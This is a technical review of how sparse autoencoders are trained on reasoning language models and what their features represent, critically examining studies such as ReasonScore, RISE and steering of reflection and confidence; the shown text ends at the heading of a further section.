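# Structure of sparse autoencoder latent spaces in reasoning language models

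## What a sparse autoencoder extracts from a reasoning model

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network trained on the internal activations of a larger one. It rewrites each activation, which is a long list of numbers, as a sum of a few directions from a large learned set. Each direction belongs to one unit of the SAE, called a feature. Researchers hope that a feature will stand for something a person can name, and some do. Shu, Wu and colleagues (2025) report in *A Survey on Sparse Autoencoders* that Anthropic found a feature for sycophantic praise in Claude 3 Sonnet, and that OpenAI found one in GPT-4 for the idea that humans have flaws.

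Since 2025 several groups have applied sparse autoencoders to reasoning models, which are language models that write out long working before they answer. The groups broadly agree that some features activate at key points in that working, such as when the model rechecks a result, but they disagree about what those features represent. Galichin, Dontsov and colleagues (2026), in *I Have Covered All the Bases Here*, think these features correspond to reasoning behaviours such as uncertainty, exploration and reflection. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Fantastic Reasoning Behaviors and Where to Find Them*, argue that the features are also organised by response length, the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) in the whole response. Ma, Liang and colleagues (2026) dispute both views in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?*. They argue that many such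 features detect wording that accompanies reasoning, such as the word "wait", and that sparsity can favour such cues.

### Reasoning traces and the residual stream

A reasoning model has learned, through fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, to write a long chain of thought, called a reasoning trace, before it answers. OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek-R1 are early examples. Galichin and colleagues asked one such model to convert the point (0, 3) to polar coordinates. The point lies 3 units up the vertical axis, so the answer is (3, π/2). A person could write that in one line, but the model's trace ran to about 1,500 tokens. Zhang and colleagues gave the same problem to a different model, which found the angle early, wrote "Wait, let me think again", and found the same angle again.

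Researchers usually split a trace into steps, each one sentence or one line-separated segment. A step counts as reflection if it re-examines an earlier step, and as backtracking if it drops the current approach for another.

In a transformer, the architecture behind these models, each token has a vector called the residual stream. Each layer reads this vector and adds its output to it. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) defines the stream as the sum of the token's embedding (its starting vector) and the outputs of all the layers so far. The attention part of a layer also copies information from one token's stream to another's, so the vector at the end of a sentence can carry a good deal of information about the sentence. These vectors have hundreds of entries in small models, tens of thousands in large ones, and 4,096 in the model Galichin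 and colleagues studied.

Few neurons in a language model have a single meaning. In *Towards Monosemanticity*, Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023) describe a neuron in a small language model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. They suggest the cause is superposition, in which the network represents more features than it has neurons by giving each feature its own combination of neurons. This works tolerably well when few features are present at once, because the overlapping combinations then seldom interfere. Individual entries of the residual stream are even less likely to be meaningful, because, as Elhage and colleagues point out, rotating the whole space together with every matrix that reads from or writes to it would leave the model's behavior exactly the same.

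### Encoder, decoder and loss

An SAE is an attempt to undo the mixing. For an activation x it computes

```
f = ReLU(W_enc x + b_enc)
x̂ = b_dec + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + … + f_m d_m
```

The first line is the encoder. It multiplies the activation by a learned matrix, adds a learned offset, and applies ReLU, which replaces negative results with zero. Each entry of f is the activation strength of one feature. The second line is the decoder, where each active feature adds its own vector, called its decoder direction, in proportion to its strength. Together, the decoder directions form the dictionary. The dictionary normally has many more directions than the activation has entries. Galichin and colleagues use 65,536 directions for activations of 4,096 numbers.

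Training minimises a loss with two terms:

```
L = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ(f₁ + f₂ + … + f_m)
```

The first term is the squared error of the reconstruction. The second is the L1 penalty, which adds λ to the loss for every unit of feature strength. Shu and colleagues note that without some penalty, the SAE could memorise its input without separating any features.

A toy case shows how much work the second term does. Take an activation of only two numbers, x = (3, 4), set the offsets to zero, and let the dictionary hold three directions of length one: d₁ = (1, 0), d₂ = (0, 1) and d₃ = (0.6, 0.8). Then

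```
3·d₁ + 4·d₂             = (3, 4)    total strength 7
1.5·d₁ + 2·d₂ + 2.5·d₃  = (3, 4)    total strength 6
5·d₃                    = (3, 4)    total strength 5
```

All three reconstructions are exact, so only the L1 penalty distinguishes them, and it is lowest for the last. Suppose d₁ meant "an equation is in progress", d₂ "the line is ending" and d₃ "an earlier result is in doubt". The same activation could then be read as either the routine end of an equation or a moment of doubt, and the sparsity penalty, rather than anything in x itself, would determine which.

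### L1, TopK and JumpReLU

The L1 penalty is meant to reduce the number of active features, but it also shrinks the strengths of those that stay active. In the toy case, if feature 3 has strength z, the loss is (5 − z)² + λz. With λ = 1, this is smallest at z = 4.5, so the SAE reconstructs x as (2.7, 3.6) instead of (3, 4). An SAE can also lower the penalty without making its features sparser. Rajamanoharan, Lieberum and colleagues (2024) observe in *Jumping Ahead* that halving every feature strength and doubling every decoder direction halves the penalty but leaves the reconstruction unchanged. Training therefore usually holds decoder directions to unit length. Galichin and colleagues instead multiply each strength in the penalty by the length of its decoder direction.

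Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024) drop the penalty in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*. Their TopK encoder keeps the k largest values and sets the rest to zero, so the number of active features is fixed in advance and no penalty shrinks the values it keeps. If the encoder in the toy case measures how far x extends along each direction, it gets 3, 4 and 5. Plain ReLU keeps all three, and the decoder returns (6, 8), twice what it should. TopK with k = 1 keeps only the 5, and the decoder returns (3, 4). A variant called BatchTopK keeps an average of k values per activation across a whole batch, so one token can use more features than another.

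Rajamanoharan and colleagues proposed JumpReLU, which gives each feature a threshold. Values below the threshold become zero, and values above it stay the same. With every threshold at 4.5, the toy encoder again keeps only the 5. Plain ReLU could exclude the 3 and the 4 by subtracting 4 from every value, but feature 3 would then have a strength of 1 instead of the 5 it needs. Their penalty, L0, counts active features regardless of strength. This count does not change when a parameter changes slightly, so gradient descent cannot use it directly. They instead estimate a slope from the values close to the threshold.

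Zhang and colleagues, whose study is the source of the length claim, print their loss with an L0 penalty and an ordinary ReLU. That combination gives no training signal for sparsity, so their code presumably uses a substitute for L0, most likely L1. If it does use L1, the shrinkage applies to their features too.

On average, about 85 of the 65,536 features in Galichin and colleagues' SAE are active on a token. The reconstruction accounts for a respectable 84.2% of the variance in the activations, but the features do not capture the remaining sixth or so.

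### One activation per token, or one per step

The standard input to an SAE is the activation of a single token, so each token is one training example. Galichin and colleagues train this way on a billion tokens, half from general chat data and half from reasoning traces.

Zhang and colleagues think the token is the wrong unit because the same token can play different parts in different contexts. They split each response into steps at a delimiter token, run the model over the text again, and keep only the residual-stream vector at each delimiter, so each step contributes one activation. They trained their main SAE, which has 2,048 features, on responses to 500 questions from the MATH dataset, which is far less data than a billion tokens. A step activation is still a token activation, taken only at delimiters. The SAE therefore receives information about earlier tokens, such as "wait", only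 if attention has carried it forward to the delimiter.

*Step-Level Sparse Autoencoder for Reasoning Process Interpretation* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes another design with nearly the same name. Its encoder is a small language model that reads the earlier steps and the current one, then compresses the current step into a sparse vector. The decoder also receives the earlier steps and must reproduce the current step word for word. Because the decoder already has the context, the sparse vector needs to hold only what the current step adds. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, a classifier using that vector predicts the step's length with an error of 2.10, compared with 25.79 for the better of two token-level SAEs and 28.04 for a naive baseline. The encoder has already read the whole step, so this result reflects what the vector stores and is not evidence that the model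 plans ahead. It also concerns the length of a single step rather than the whole response.

The clearest evidence that the unit an SAE encodes matters comes from *Beyond Token Scale* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2026), which compares several SAEs trained on the same text and the same layer of one model. One version encodes the average activation over a span of 32 to 512 tokens. Among 1,000 randomly drawn features, 34.8% of span-level features tracked a stable concept that no surface rule could explain, compared with 17.2% for a token-level SAE. After the researchers removed the cue words from passages of reasoning, the span-level SAE still detected backtracking with 66% recall, while two token-level SAEs stayed under 5%. The model was a base model without later training in reasoning, so the figures may not carry over to reasoning models. Still, they are reason enough not to assume that findings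 about token-level features apply to step-level features, or the reverse.

### Two meanings of "structure"

In papers, "structure" in an SAE's features can refer to which features fire together, on the same tokens or the same kind of text. It can also refer to how the decoder directions are arranged, that is, which ones point nearly the same way and whether they fall into groups.

Features with similar decoder directions need not fire together. In the toy dictionary, d₂ and d₃ point in similar directions, yet under TopK with k = 1 they can never be active together. Similar directions can largely substitute for each other, so a sparse code has little reason to use both. *The Geometry of Concepts* (2024) tests how closely joint firing and geometry agree. The study groups features by how often they fire together, then trains a simple classifier to predict a feature's group from its decoder direction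 alone. As a control, it repeats the test with random directions. Measuring joint firing with the phi coefficient, a correlation for yes-or-no variables, gave the best match between the groups and the geometry.

*Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* (2026) suggests one reason the two might go together. Place cells in the hippocampus each fire when an animal is in one small region of its environment, and together they cover the whole environment. Features could cover a continuous quantity in the same way, with each active over part of its range and the whole group forming a curve or surface. Response length might be one such quantity, though that is speculation.

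Zhang and colleagues group reasoning steps by a label, such as reflection, and assign that label to the features that fire most strongly on the group. They then look at where those features' decoder directions lie. They also apply this procedure to long and short responses, and conclude from the resulting clusters that reasoning models have an implicit inductive bias.

An inductive bias is a learner's tendency to reach some solutions rather than others when its data don't determine which. Two networks can fit the same training examples equally well but treat new ones differently because their architectures or training procedures favor different solutions. An SAE also shows an inductive bias when it uses 5·d₃ rather than either of two equally exact alternatives.

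### Difference of means and steering

The simplest way to find a direction for a behaviour does without an SAE. One collects activations from text that shows the behaviour and from text that does not, averages each set, and subtracts:

```
v = mean(h⁺) − mean(h⁻)
```

If reflective steps average (3, 4) and all others average (1, 4), the difference of means is (2, 0). Zhang and colleagues object that the method needs labels, and that reasoning behaviours are fluid and hard to label. Another weakness is that v picks up everything that differs on average between the two sets, so if reflective steps tend to come late in a trace, v will partly represent how late a step comes. Contrastive selection, which picks out the SAE features that differ most in activation between two sets of text, has the same weakness.

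Steering is the test of whether a direction does anything. A researcher changes the activations while the model is writing and watches what happens to the text. Galichin and colleagues steer by addition:

```
x′ = x + γ · f_max · d
```

Here d is the feature's decoder direction, f_max is the greatest strength the feature reaches on a sample of reasoning text, and γ sets the dose, which is 2 in their benchmark runs. Zhang and colleagues steer by projection, at the last token of each step. With w as a direction of length one,

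```
h′ = h − w(wᵀh)    to suppress
h′ = h + w(wᵀh)    to amplify
```

The quantity wᵀh is how far h already extends along w. For h = (3, 4) and w = (1, 0), it is 3, so suppression gives (0, 4) and amplification gives (6, 4). Adding a fixed 2·w would give (5, 4), and it would add the same 2 to any other activation. Addition can therefore introduce a direction that was absent, while projection only rescales the component already there. Projection does nothing when wᵀh is zero, and when wᵀh is negative, amplification pushes the activation further in the direction opposite w.

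### UMAP and the silhouette score

Researchers often use UMAP (Uniform Manifold Approximation and Projection) to view thousands of decoder directions at once. It links each high-dimensional point to its nearest neighbours, then arranges the points on a plane so that linked ones end up close together. Zhang and colleagues measure nearness by cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between two directions, which is 0.8 for d₂ and d₃ above.

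Distances on a UMAP plot are misleading because the method prioritises keeping neighbours together and loses most other information. The gap between two clusters on the plot is a poor guide to their distance in the original space, and a cluster that looks compact may be a loose group. The layout also changes with the random starting position and the number of neighbours per point, and if that number is small, even patternless data can break up into clumps. A UMAP plot can reasonably suggest that clusters exist, but it is weak confirmation that they do.

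The silhouette score puts a number on the separation. For one point, let a be its average distance to the other members of its own group, and b its average distance to the members of the nearest other group. Then

```
s = (b − a) / max(a, b)
```

A point with a = 0.2 and b = 0.5 scores 0.3/0.5 = 0.6. With the two distances swapped, it scores −0.6, which means the point is closer to the other group than to its own. A grouping's score is the average over its points, where 1 means perfect separation and values near 0 mean the groups overlap.

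The score depends on where one measures the distances, and distances taken from UMAP coordinates include the map's distortions. Zhang and colleagues rescale their scores across the model's layers before plotting them, so the plot shows at what depth the groups separate best but not how well they separate at any depth. Raw scores that rise from 0.01 to 0.05 would produce the same curve as raw scores that rise from 0.1 to 0.5.

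### The models behind the evidence

Most of the evidence comes from open models with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters, far smaller than the leading models of 2026. Zhang and colleagues work mainly with a 1.5-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 (trained on its outputs) and extend part of the analysis to Qwen3-8B. Galichin and colleagues use an 8-billion-parameter model related to Zhang's distilled model. Yang and colleagues use models with 0.5 and 1 billion parameters.

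An exception is *Under the Hood of a Reasoning Model*, in which the interpretability company Goodfire presents two SAEs for the full DeepSeek-R1. Goodfire found that steering this kind of model required some new techniques. Gao and colleagues found that a larger language model needs a larger SAE to reach the same reconstruction error with the same number of active features. Their SAE for GPT-4 had 16 million features.

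## The view that features correspond to reasoning behaviours

DeepSeek-R1 writes "wait", "maybe" and "alternatively" far more often than a textbook does, and it tends to write them where its reasoning changes course. Galichin and colleagues take these words as a sign of a particular internal state. If the model is in such a state when it doubts a result, an SAE should have features that are active at that moment, and the words can help find them. Zhang and colleagues take a similar view, but instead of starting from words, they train an SAE on whole reasoning steps and then check which features respond to steps where the model reflects or backtracks.

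Activations alone can't show that a feature corresponds to a reasoning behaviour, because a feature for doubt and a feature for the word "wait" would be active in mostly the same places. Both teams therefore rely on steering. If a feature corresponds to reflection, amplifying it should produce more reflection and suppressing it should produce less, ideally without changing much else.

### ReasonScore

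Galichin and colleagues built their word list by comparing reference solutions with DeepSeek-R1's traces for the same problems, both taken from the public dataset OpenThoughts-114K. They ranked words by how much more frequent they were in the traces, cut the list off where the differences levelled out, and dropped words that are common in books. They then picked ten words by hand, guided partly by research on the language people use when they explore an idea together. AIRI, the Moscow institute where most of the team work, gives "wait", "maybe", "alternatively" and "however" as examples.

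The team's metric, ReasonScore, measures how far a feature concentrates its activation on these ten words. The simplest version compares two shares:

```
s = (share on reasoning words) − (share on all other tokens)
```

The first share is the feature's average activation on the reasoning words divided by the sum of these averages for all features. The second share is the same ratio for the remaining tokens. A feature's share doesn't increase if reasoning words raise every feature's activation by the same factor.

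A feature involved in a change of direction might be active slightly before or after the word. The next version therefore uses a window around each word that includes the two tokens before it and the three after it.

The last addition is a penalty for features that respond to only one or two of the ten words. Let p(r) be the feature's average activation near word r, as a fraction of the total over all ten words. Then

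```
H = −(1/log 10) · Σ p(r) log p(r)
ReasonScore = (share inside windows) · H^0.7 − (share outside windows)
```

H is an entropy, scaled so that it equals 1 for a feature that responds equally to all ten words and 0 for a feature that responds to just one. The exponent of 0.7 slightly reduces the penalty.

Suppose a feature accounts for 0.4% of all activation inside the windows and 0.1% outside them. If it responds equally to all ten words, its ReasonScore is 0.3%. If it responds to only two of them, equally, H is 0.30, the multiplier is 0.43, and the score drops to about 0.07%. If it responds only to "wait", the score is −0.1%, lower than that of a feature that never activates.

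The penalty therefore excludes a detector for the single word "wait", but a detector for hesitant wording in general would still score about as well as a feature for doubt itself. Ma and colleagues test for that possibility directly.

### From 200 candidates to 46 features

The SAE takes activations from layer 19 of DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, a 32-layer Llama model that DeepSeek fine-tuned on R1's outputs. Galichin and colleagues computed ReasonScore on 10 million tokens of reasoning traces and kept the top 0.3% of the 65,536 features (about 200).

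They then read the text on which each of the 200 features was active. A feature passed if the relevant concept was reliably present whenever the feature was active, the feature activated across varied reasoning tasks, and it changed the probabilities of words that made sense for reasoning. Forty-six passed. The team describes them in terms of three behaviours: uncertainty (feature 61104, for example), exploration (25953) and reflection (4395 and 46691).

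The other 154 features may still be related to reasoning. Galichin and colleagues say only that they could not classify them confidently because the activation patterns were ambiguous. But they could settle on a meaning for fewer than one in four of the top-scoring features, so a high ReasonScore is weak evidence that a feature is related to reasoning until someone has examined it.

As a second check, the team generated responses with each of the 46 features at strengths from strong suppression to strong amplification, and asked GPT-4o to describe what changed. Five features fell into a mixed group. Several of the other groups fit the view well, with names like "Self-Correction, Backtracking" and "Exploration of Multiple Methods". Others, such as "Semantic Elaboration, Conceptual Depth", fit it less well, since that name could easily describe a change of prose style. GPT-4o was also describing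 the effects of strongly suppressing or amplifying a feature, which may not match what the feature responds to in ordinary text.

### Steering one feature at a time

The team first tried all 46 features on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems. Nine raised accuracy by at least half a point, 29 made no difference or cost up to two points, and eight cost up to four. They took the nine best forward, along with feature 3942, which shortened responses at little cost. Their table has results for seven of these ten. Accuracy is a majority vote over four responses. Without steering, the model scored 53.3% on AIME 2024, 93.2% on MATH-500 and 50.0% on GPQA Diamond, and its traces averaged about 12,400, 3,900 and 7,900 tokens. Amplifying each feature changed accuracy (in percentage points) and trace length (in per cent, rounded) as follows:

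| Feature amplified | AIME accuracy | MATH accuracy | GPQA accuracy | AIME length | MATH length | GPQA length |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3942 | +3.4 | −0.2 | −3.5 | −10% | −13% | −15% |
| 4395 | +3.4 | +2.2 | +2.0 | +19% | +5% | +8% |
| 16441 | +6.7 | +1.8 | +4.0 | +13% | +5% | +5% |
| 16778 | +3.4 | +0.8 | +1.0 | +14% | +21% | +14% |
| 25953 | +6.7 | +1.0 | +3.0 | +3% | +8% | +3% |
| 46691 | +3.4 | +1.0 | +4.0 | +13% | +8% | +1% |
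| 61104 | +13.4 | +1.8 | +3.0 | −3% | −8% | −5% |

The largest change is on AIME 2024, an American mathematics competition for strong school students, where steering feature 61104 raises accuracy by 13.4 points to 66.7%. AIME 2024 has only 30 problems, so this is a gain from 16 correct answers to 20. Even if the steered model solved four new problems and lost none, this is weak evidence, because if steering had no effect and each change were equally likely to go either way, all four would go the same way one time in eight. Steering each of the seven features also beats the baseline on AIME, even for feature 3942, which does worse than the baseline on the other two benchmarks. All seven are compared with the same unsteered run, so if that run scored slightly low by chance, every feature would look helpful.

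MATH-500 is much larger, but the team had already used it to choose the features, so part of the gain probably comes from that selection. GPQA Diamond, a set of 198 graduate-level science questions, is the cleanest test of the three. Six features gain one to four points on it, or two to eight questions, so the changes are small but all positive.

The abstract pairs a 2.2% improvement with traces that are 20.5% longer, but these MATH-500 figures come from different features. Feature 4395 gained the 2.2 points and lengthened traces by about 5%, while feature 16778 gained 0.8 points and lengthened them by 20.5%. Feature 61104, which had the largest AIME gain, shortened traces on all three benchmarks, by 3% to 8%. The table therefore doesn't support the simple explanation that these features improve answers by making the model think for longer. It is also slightly odd that amplifying a feature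 for uncertainty shortens traces, since more doubt might be expected to lead to more checking.

The effect on length is more convincing than the effect on accuracy. Five of the seven features lengthen traces on every benchmark, and feature 3942 shortens them by 10% to 15%. However, the results include no row for a feature unrelated to reasoning, so it is hard to know how much of the change would come from steering any feature by that amount. A comparison with the base model's features showed that few of the seven exist before reasoning training, which is a reason to think they are not just general features for English hesitation.

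### Choosing features by their effect on the output

A feature can be active near a word without much affecting what the model writes next. Fang, Wang and colleagues (2026) raise this problem with ReasonScore in *Controllable LLM Reasoning via Sparse Autoencoder-Based Steering*, and instead select features by their effect on the output. They study five strategies: restating the problem, planning a sub-task, backtracking, verifying by another method, and reasoning from a hypothesis. For each strategy, they compile a short list of keywords from real traces, such as "earlier" and "previous" for backtracking.

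In the first stage, Fang and colleagues multiply each decoder direction by the unembedding matrix, which turns the model's final activation into a score for every token in its vocabulary. The product shows how much the feature raises or lowers each token's score. They keep a feature if at least two of the ten tokens it raises most are keywords for the strategy and it raises the score of each of those keywords by enough. This leaves 143 of 65,536 features in the model that Galichin and colleagues studied and 357 in Qwen3-8B. In the second stage, Fang and colleagues steer with each remaining feature on 50 responses to old AIME problems and select the one that most often makes the strategy more frequent.

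They then used ReasonScore to pick the same number of features and tested how many could control a strategy. In the Llama model, 33% could, compared with 61% of the features from their own first stage. In Qwen3-8B, the figures were 27% and 52%. The comparison somewhat favours their method, because it tests features on steering and their first stage had selected features for their influence on the output. They also ran the comparison on the last layer, whereas Galichin and colleagues worked at layer 19. Even so, like the 154 discarded candidates, the result suggests that many features with high ReasonScores have no recognisable effect.

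In the main test, three language models judged whether a steered continuation of 512 tokens used the strategy more often than an unsteered one. On AIME problems, steering with the best SAE feature succeeded 76% of the time, compared with 62% for steering with a difference of means and 41% for raising the scores of the keywords. On GPQA, the figures were 87%, 72% and 49%. The baseline for these success rates is above zero, because a change that merely scrambled the text would sometimes increase the strategy by chance.

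Fang and colleagues conclude that the features encode strategies at a deeper level than words, because the features outperformed keyword boosting. In their example, boosting the word "another" led the model to write "check m=another value" and carry on as before, while the SAE feature led it to look for a different approach.

The problem with this argument is that their main SAEs are on the last layer. After that layer, the model only rescales the vector and multiplies it by the unembedding matrix, so adding a fixed direction there amounts, apart from the rescaling, to adding a fixed bonus or penalty to each token's score. Keyword boosting does the same for far fewer tokens. The gap between 76% and 41% therefore shows that the SAE's token adjustments work far better than boosting a handful of keywords, but it can't show that the feature represents anything more than a preference for certain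 tokens.

The comparison of layers is better evidence. Qwen3-8B has 36 layers, and features from every layer tested beyond the 20th steered about equally well. A change at layer 23 passes through a dozen more layers before it reaches the output, so it could affect the computation and not only the choice of the next word. Features from shallow layers steered poorly, and fewer of them passed the first stage. However, that stage treats early layers as if they fed straight into the output, so it would probably find fewer features there anyway.

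Fang and colleagues also tried to correct wrong answers by adding the word "wait" to responses that had ended in an error and steering the reasoning that followed. A small trained network chose among fifteen features to steer. For the Llama model, this corrected 33% of the errors on MATH-500, compared with 21% for adding "wait" alone. The average advantage across both models and three benchmarks was 7 percentage points. On AIME 2025, the Llama model's correction rate rose from 1% to only 6%.

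Suppression also worked, on a small scale. Subtracting the feature for verifying by another method throughout each response reduced the behaviour from 13 occurrences per response to 9 and shortened the traces from about 14,000 tokens to 12,000. The model solved 13 AIME 2024 problems, down from 14. A feature that governs verification should have this effect, though the reduction was only partial.

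### RISE and the labelling of steps

Zhang and colleagues presented their method, RISE ("Reasoning behavior Interpretability via Sparse auto-Encoder"), at the machine learning conference ICML in 2026. They study DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, whose activations have 1,536 entries. Their dictionary has 2,048 features, so it is only a third larger than the activations, whereas Galichin and colleagues' dictionary is sixteen times larger than the activations it was trained on. Zhang and colleagues argue that a small dictionary should be enough because reasoning behaviours are much simpler than language as a whole.

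Results from a step-level SAE only partly support the case for encoding steps rather than tokens. Yang and colleagues trained classifiers to predict whether a step was correct, which does not depend simply on its vocabulary. On GSM8K, the best step-level features gave 80.6% accuracy and the best token-level features gave 74.4%. On MATH-500, the token-level features were slightly more accurate, at 86.9% compared with 86.2%. This suggests that token-level features can hold information about a whole step, although the language models studied had no special training in reasoning.

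The RISE SAE is trained without labels. Zhang and colleagues later label its features using GPT-5, which sorted every step into reflection, backtracking or other. On a UMAP plot of the decoder directions, the reflection and backtracking features form fairly compact clusters, while the "other" features spread across the whole plot.

Reflection and backtracking are hard to tell apart. Silhouette scores show that both are much better separated from "other" than from each other, and some features are strongly active for both. This is not very surprising, because a step such as "Wait, that can't be right. Alternatively, I could factor it" does both, and GPT-5 had to choose one label. If there are internal states behind these behaviours, the SAE may have found a single "stop and reconsider" state that sometimes leads to a check and sometimes to a new approach.

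The labels themselves stay close to wording. The prompt gave GPT-5 one step at a time, without the steps before it, so GPT-5 had to judge from the language of a sentence whether it re-examined earlier work. Zhang and colleagues also tried a keyword matcher that labels a step as reflection if it contains phrases like "Wait", "verify" or "make sure", and as backtracking if it contains "Alternatively" or "another approach". It agreed with each of the language models on more than 85% of steps. They present this as a sign that the labels are reliable, and it is, but it also means that a short list of phrases reproduces most of them. (Some of the agreement is cheap, since the easy steps with no sign of either behaviour count towards it.)

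### Steering reflection

Zhang and colleagues steer reflection with a single vector. To build it, they exclude features that are strongly active for more than one behaviour and average the decoder directions of the remaining reflection features. The experiment therefore tests these features as a group, not individually.

On the polar coordinates problem, the unsteered model wrote four reflection steps. It wrote six with the vector amplified and two with the vector suppressed, and the answer was right each time. On AIME 2025, which also has 30 problems, they varied the dose α:

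| α | −1.5 | −1 | 0 | 1 | 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reflection steps | 58.6 | 73.6 | 90.5 | 131.0 | 166.9 |

The relation is about as orderly as one could hope for. It does not match the formula printed beside it, though, which is

```
h′ = h − α·w(wᵀh)
```

Under this formula, α = 1 removes the reflection component and α = −1 doubles it. If that were correct, removing the component would have increased reflection from 90.5 steps to 131. Everywhere else in the paper, removal reduces reflection and amplification increases it, so the minus sign should almost certainly be a plus.

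With the sign corrected, the left half of the table is more informative. Setting α = −1 removes the whole component along the reflection vector, assuming the team rescaled the averaged vector to length one. The model still writes 73.6 reflection steps, or 81% of the usual number. The count falls to 58.6 only when α is negative enough to reverse the component. The vector clearly influences how often the model reflects, but most reflection remains when the component is removed.

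They take the vector from the final layer and apply it at the delimiter that ends each step. If they inject it at that same layer, as their description implies, it can directly affect only the choice of the next step's first token, because no later layer remains to carry the change anywhere else. The vector would then work by making the next step more or less likely to open with a word such as "Wait". The model would continue from that opening as it would from any text, and what it writes next may well be a proper check of its work. But the experiment would be acting only on the opening word, so the features would not need to represent anything more.

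Zhang and colleagues also applied the vectors, without retraining, to GPQA Diamond and to KnowLogic, a benchmark of commonsense and logical reasoning. These are the numbers of reflection and backtracking steps:

| Steering | GPQA reflection | GPQA backtracking | KnowLogic reflection | KnowLogic backtracking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 53.2 | 11.8 | 35.6 | 5.4 |
| Amplified | 62.8 | 20.3 | 51.0 | 9.4 |
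| Suppressed | 45.4 | 6.5 | 26.0 | 2.3 |

All eight changes go in the expected direction, so the vectors are not tied to the mathematics problems they came from. This supports the view, though the same opening words are used in science and logic as in mathematics. The figures are also counts, not proportions, and a longer response has more steps of every kind. Amplification lengthened the response in the polar coordinates example, so some of the extra reflection steps may be due to the added length.

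### Directions for confidence

Zhang and colleagues knew what they were looking for when they studied reflection, but they also wanted to find a behaviour that is hard to define in words, and they chose confidence. To measure it they used entropy, which depends on how evenly the model spreads its probability over possible next tokens. Lower entropy means the model is more certain of its next token. The entropy is 1.39 if four tokens each have a probability of 25%, and 0.17 if one has 97% and the other three have 1% each.

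They gave each of the 2,048 features an adjustable score and added all the decoder directions, weighted by their scores, to the step activations:

```
h′ = h + S₁d₁ + S₂d₂ + … + S₂₀₄₈d₂₀₄₈
```

They then ran the rest of the model, computed the entropy of the next token, and adjusted the scores by gradient descent for 1,000 rounds to minimise the entropy. The features with the highest scores became the confidence directions. On the UMAP plot, these lie close together and partly overlap the regions for reflection and backtracking.

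On AIME 2025, steering with them reduced reflection steps from 90.5 to 33.8 and backtracking steps from 35.5 to 5.9. This is a much larger drop in reflection than the reflection vector produced at any strength, even though the procedure used no information about reflection. Accuracy fell from 23.3% to 20.0%, a loss of one question in 30. This may mean that most of the model's reflection on these problems was not helping, but the unsteered model solved only seven of them, so it had few correct answers to lose.

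The confidence directions also come from the last layer, so they may simply lower the scores of certain words. The search uses activations at the delimiters, where entropy measures the model's uncertainty about how to open the next step. "Wait" and "Alternatively" are among the most frequent openings in unsteered text. A direction that lowers the scores of such words leaves fewer likely openings, which reduces the entropy and also removes the steps that begin with those words. Zhang and colleagues report that numbers and other tokens of routine calculation became common openings instead, which would be expected whether the model had become more confident or just less likely to write "Wait".

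Positive steering with the confidence vector raised reflection on GPQA from 53.2 to 61.4 steps, and negative steering lowered it to 37.3, the opposite of what the vector's name suggests. Steering by projection could explain this if typical activations point away from the confidence direction, because amplification would then push them further away.

A final experiment combined the top three confidence directions, with weights learned separately for each question at test time. This raised accuracy by up to 4.66 points and reduced the number of tokens by 13.69%. The result is more useful for making reasoning efficient than as evidence about what the features represent, because tuning the weights for each question could improve performance with many kinds of direction.

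### Other reasoning models

Researchers who use word lists or behaviour labels may find reflection because they went looking for it. In *Thinking vs. NoThinking*, Cheng, Lu and colleagues (2026) instead trained an SAE with 65,536 features on layer 13 of DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B and ranked the features by total activation on mathematics problems. Feature 4416 ranked highest when the model was writing out its reasoning. It activated on phrases like "let's see" and "isn't working", which fits self-correction, but also in the middle of plain arithmetic, where the model was squaring 8.97 and comparing the result with a target. In a second SAE, for responses in which the model skipped its reasoning, the top feature responded mainly to mathematical typesetting.

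Suppressing feature 4416 reduced phrases such as "wait" and "hmm" by about 19 per thousand tokens, as its label predicts, but it also changed nearly everything else about the output. The output became roughly five times as long and more repetitive, mathematical typesetting fell sharply, and the model put its final answer in the required box only 10% as often as before. Suppressing another strong feature, 28634, raised the count of hesitant phrases by 34 per thousand tokens and did similar damage to the rest of the output. Cheng and colleagues infer that the model's reasoning and its formatting share the same features. Alternatively, suppressing any of a model's most active features may disrupt it in general ways. They suppressed only the top three, so they can't compare the effects with those of suppressing an ordinary feature. Under either explanation, feature 4416 does not control self-correction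 alone.

The main evidence from a full-size reasoning model comes from Goodfire's two SAEs for the 671-billion-parameter DeepSeek-R1. One was trained on a mixed set of reasoning problems and the other on mathematics. Both are public, along with the text that most activates each feature. Goodfire reports features for backtracking and a feature it calls "Answer Quickly", number 15072. Amplifying that feature on the question "What is the meaning of life?" led R1 to answer after less thinking. Goodfire also used a division feature to change the operation R1 carried out when asked for 1024 times 2. These are selected examples rather than measured success rates, but they show that behaviour-like features are not limited to small distilled models.

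Goodfire found two unexpected effects when steering R1. First, steering from the first token of R1's reasoning had no effect. It worked only after an opening such as "Okay, so the user has asked a question about…". More than 95% of R1's English traces begin with "Okay,", and Goodfire suspects that R1 treats this stock opening as part of the prompt. Second, when Goodfire turned some features up too far, R1 returned to its original behaviour before its output became incoherent. Goodfire guesses that R1 has some internal sign of being confused and corrects course in response. If so, strong steering of a reasoning model could understate what a feature does, because the model partly undoes the change. Goodfire had not investigated either effect systematically.

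SAEs for newer open models are now easy to obtain, but few have been used to test this view. In *Qwen-Scope*, the Qwen Team (2026) released SAEs for every layer of seven Qwen3 and Qwen3.5 models. Six of the seven are base models, which have not had the later training that produces long reasoning traces, and the team's steering examples concern language and literary style. Neuronpedia (2026), an online library of SAEs, also lists some for OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss, for Olmo 3 and for Gemma 4, as well as a second set for the distilled Llama model that Galichin and colleagues studied. That second set would allow a fairly direct check on the 46 features, since a feature that reflects something in the model should also appear in an SAE that someone else trained.

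## The view that response length organises the features

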